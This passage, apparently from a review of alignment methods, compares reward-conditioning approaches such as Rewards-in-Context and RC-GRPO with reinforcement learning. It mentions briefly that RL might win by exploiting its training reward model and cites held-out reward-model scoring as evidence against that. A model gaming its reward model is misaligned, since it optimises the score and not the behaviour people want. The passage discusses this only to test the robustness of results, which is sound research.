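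The comparisons from before 2025 also used models that are now several generations old, and more recent evidence favors reinforcement learning. MOSLIM's lead was small, but Rewards-in-Context also lost clearly on conversations when Lee and colleagues scored them with reward models they hadn't used in training. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning won only by exploiting the reward model it was trained on. Conditioning can still help prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as it did for Qwen2.5 in the RC-GRPO experiments.
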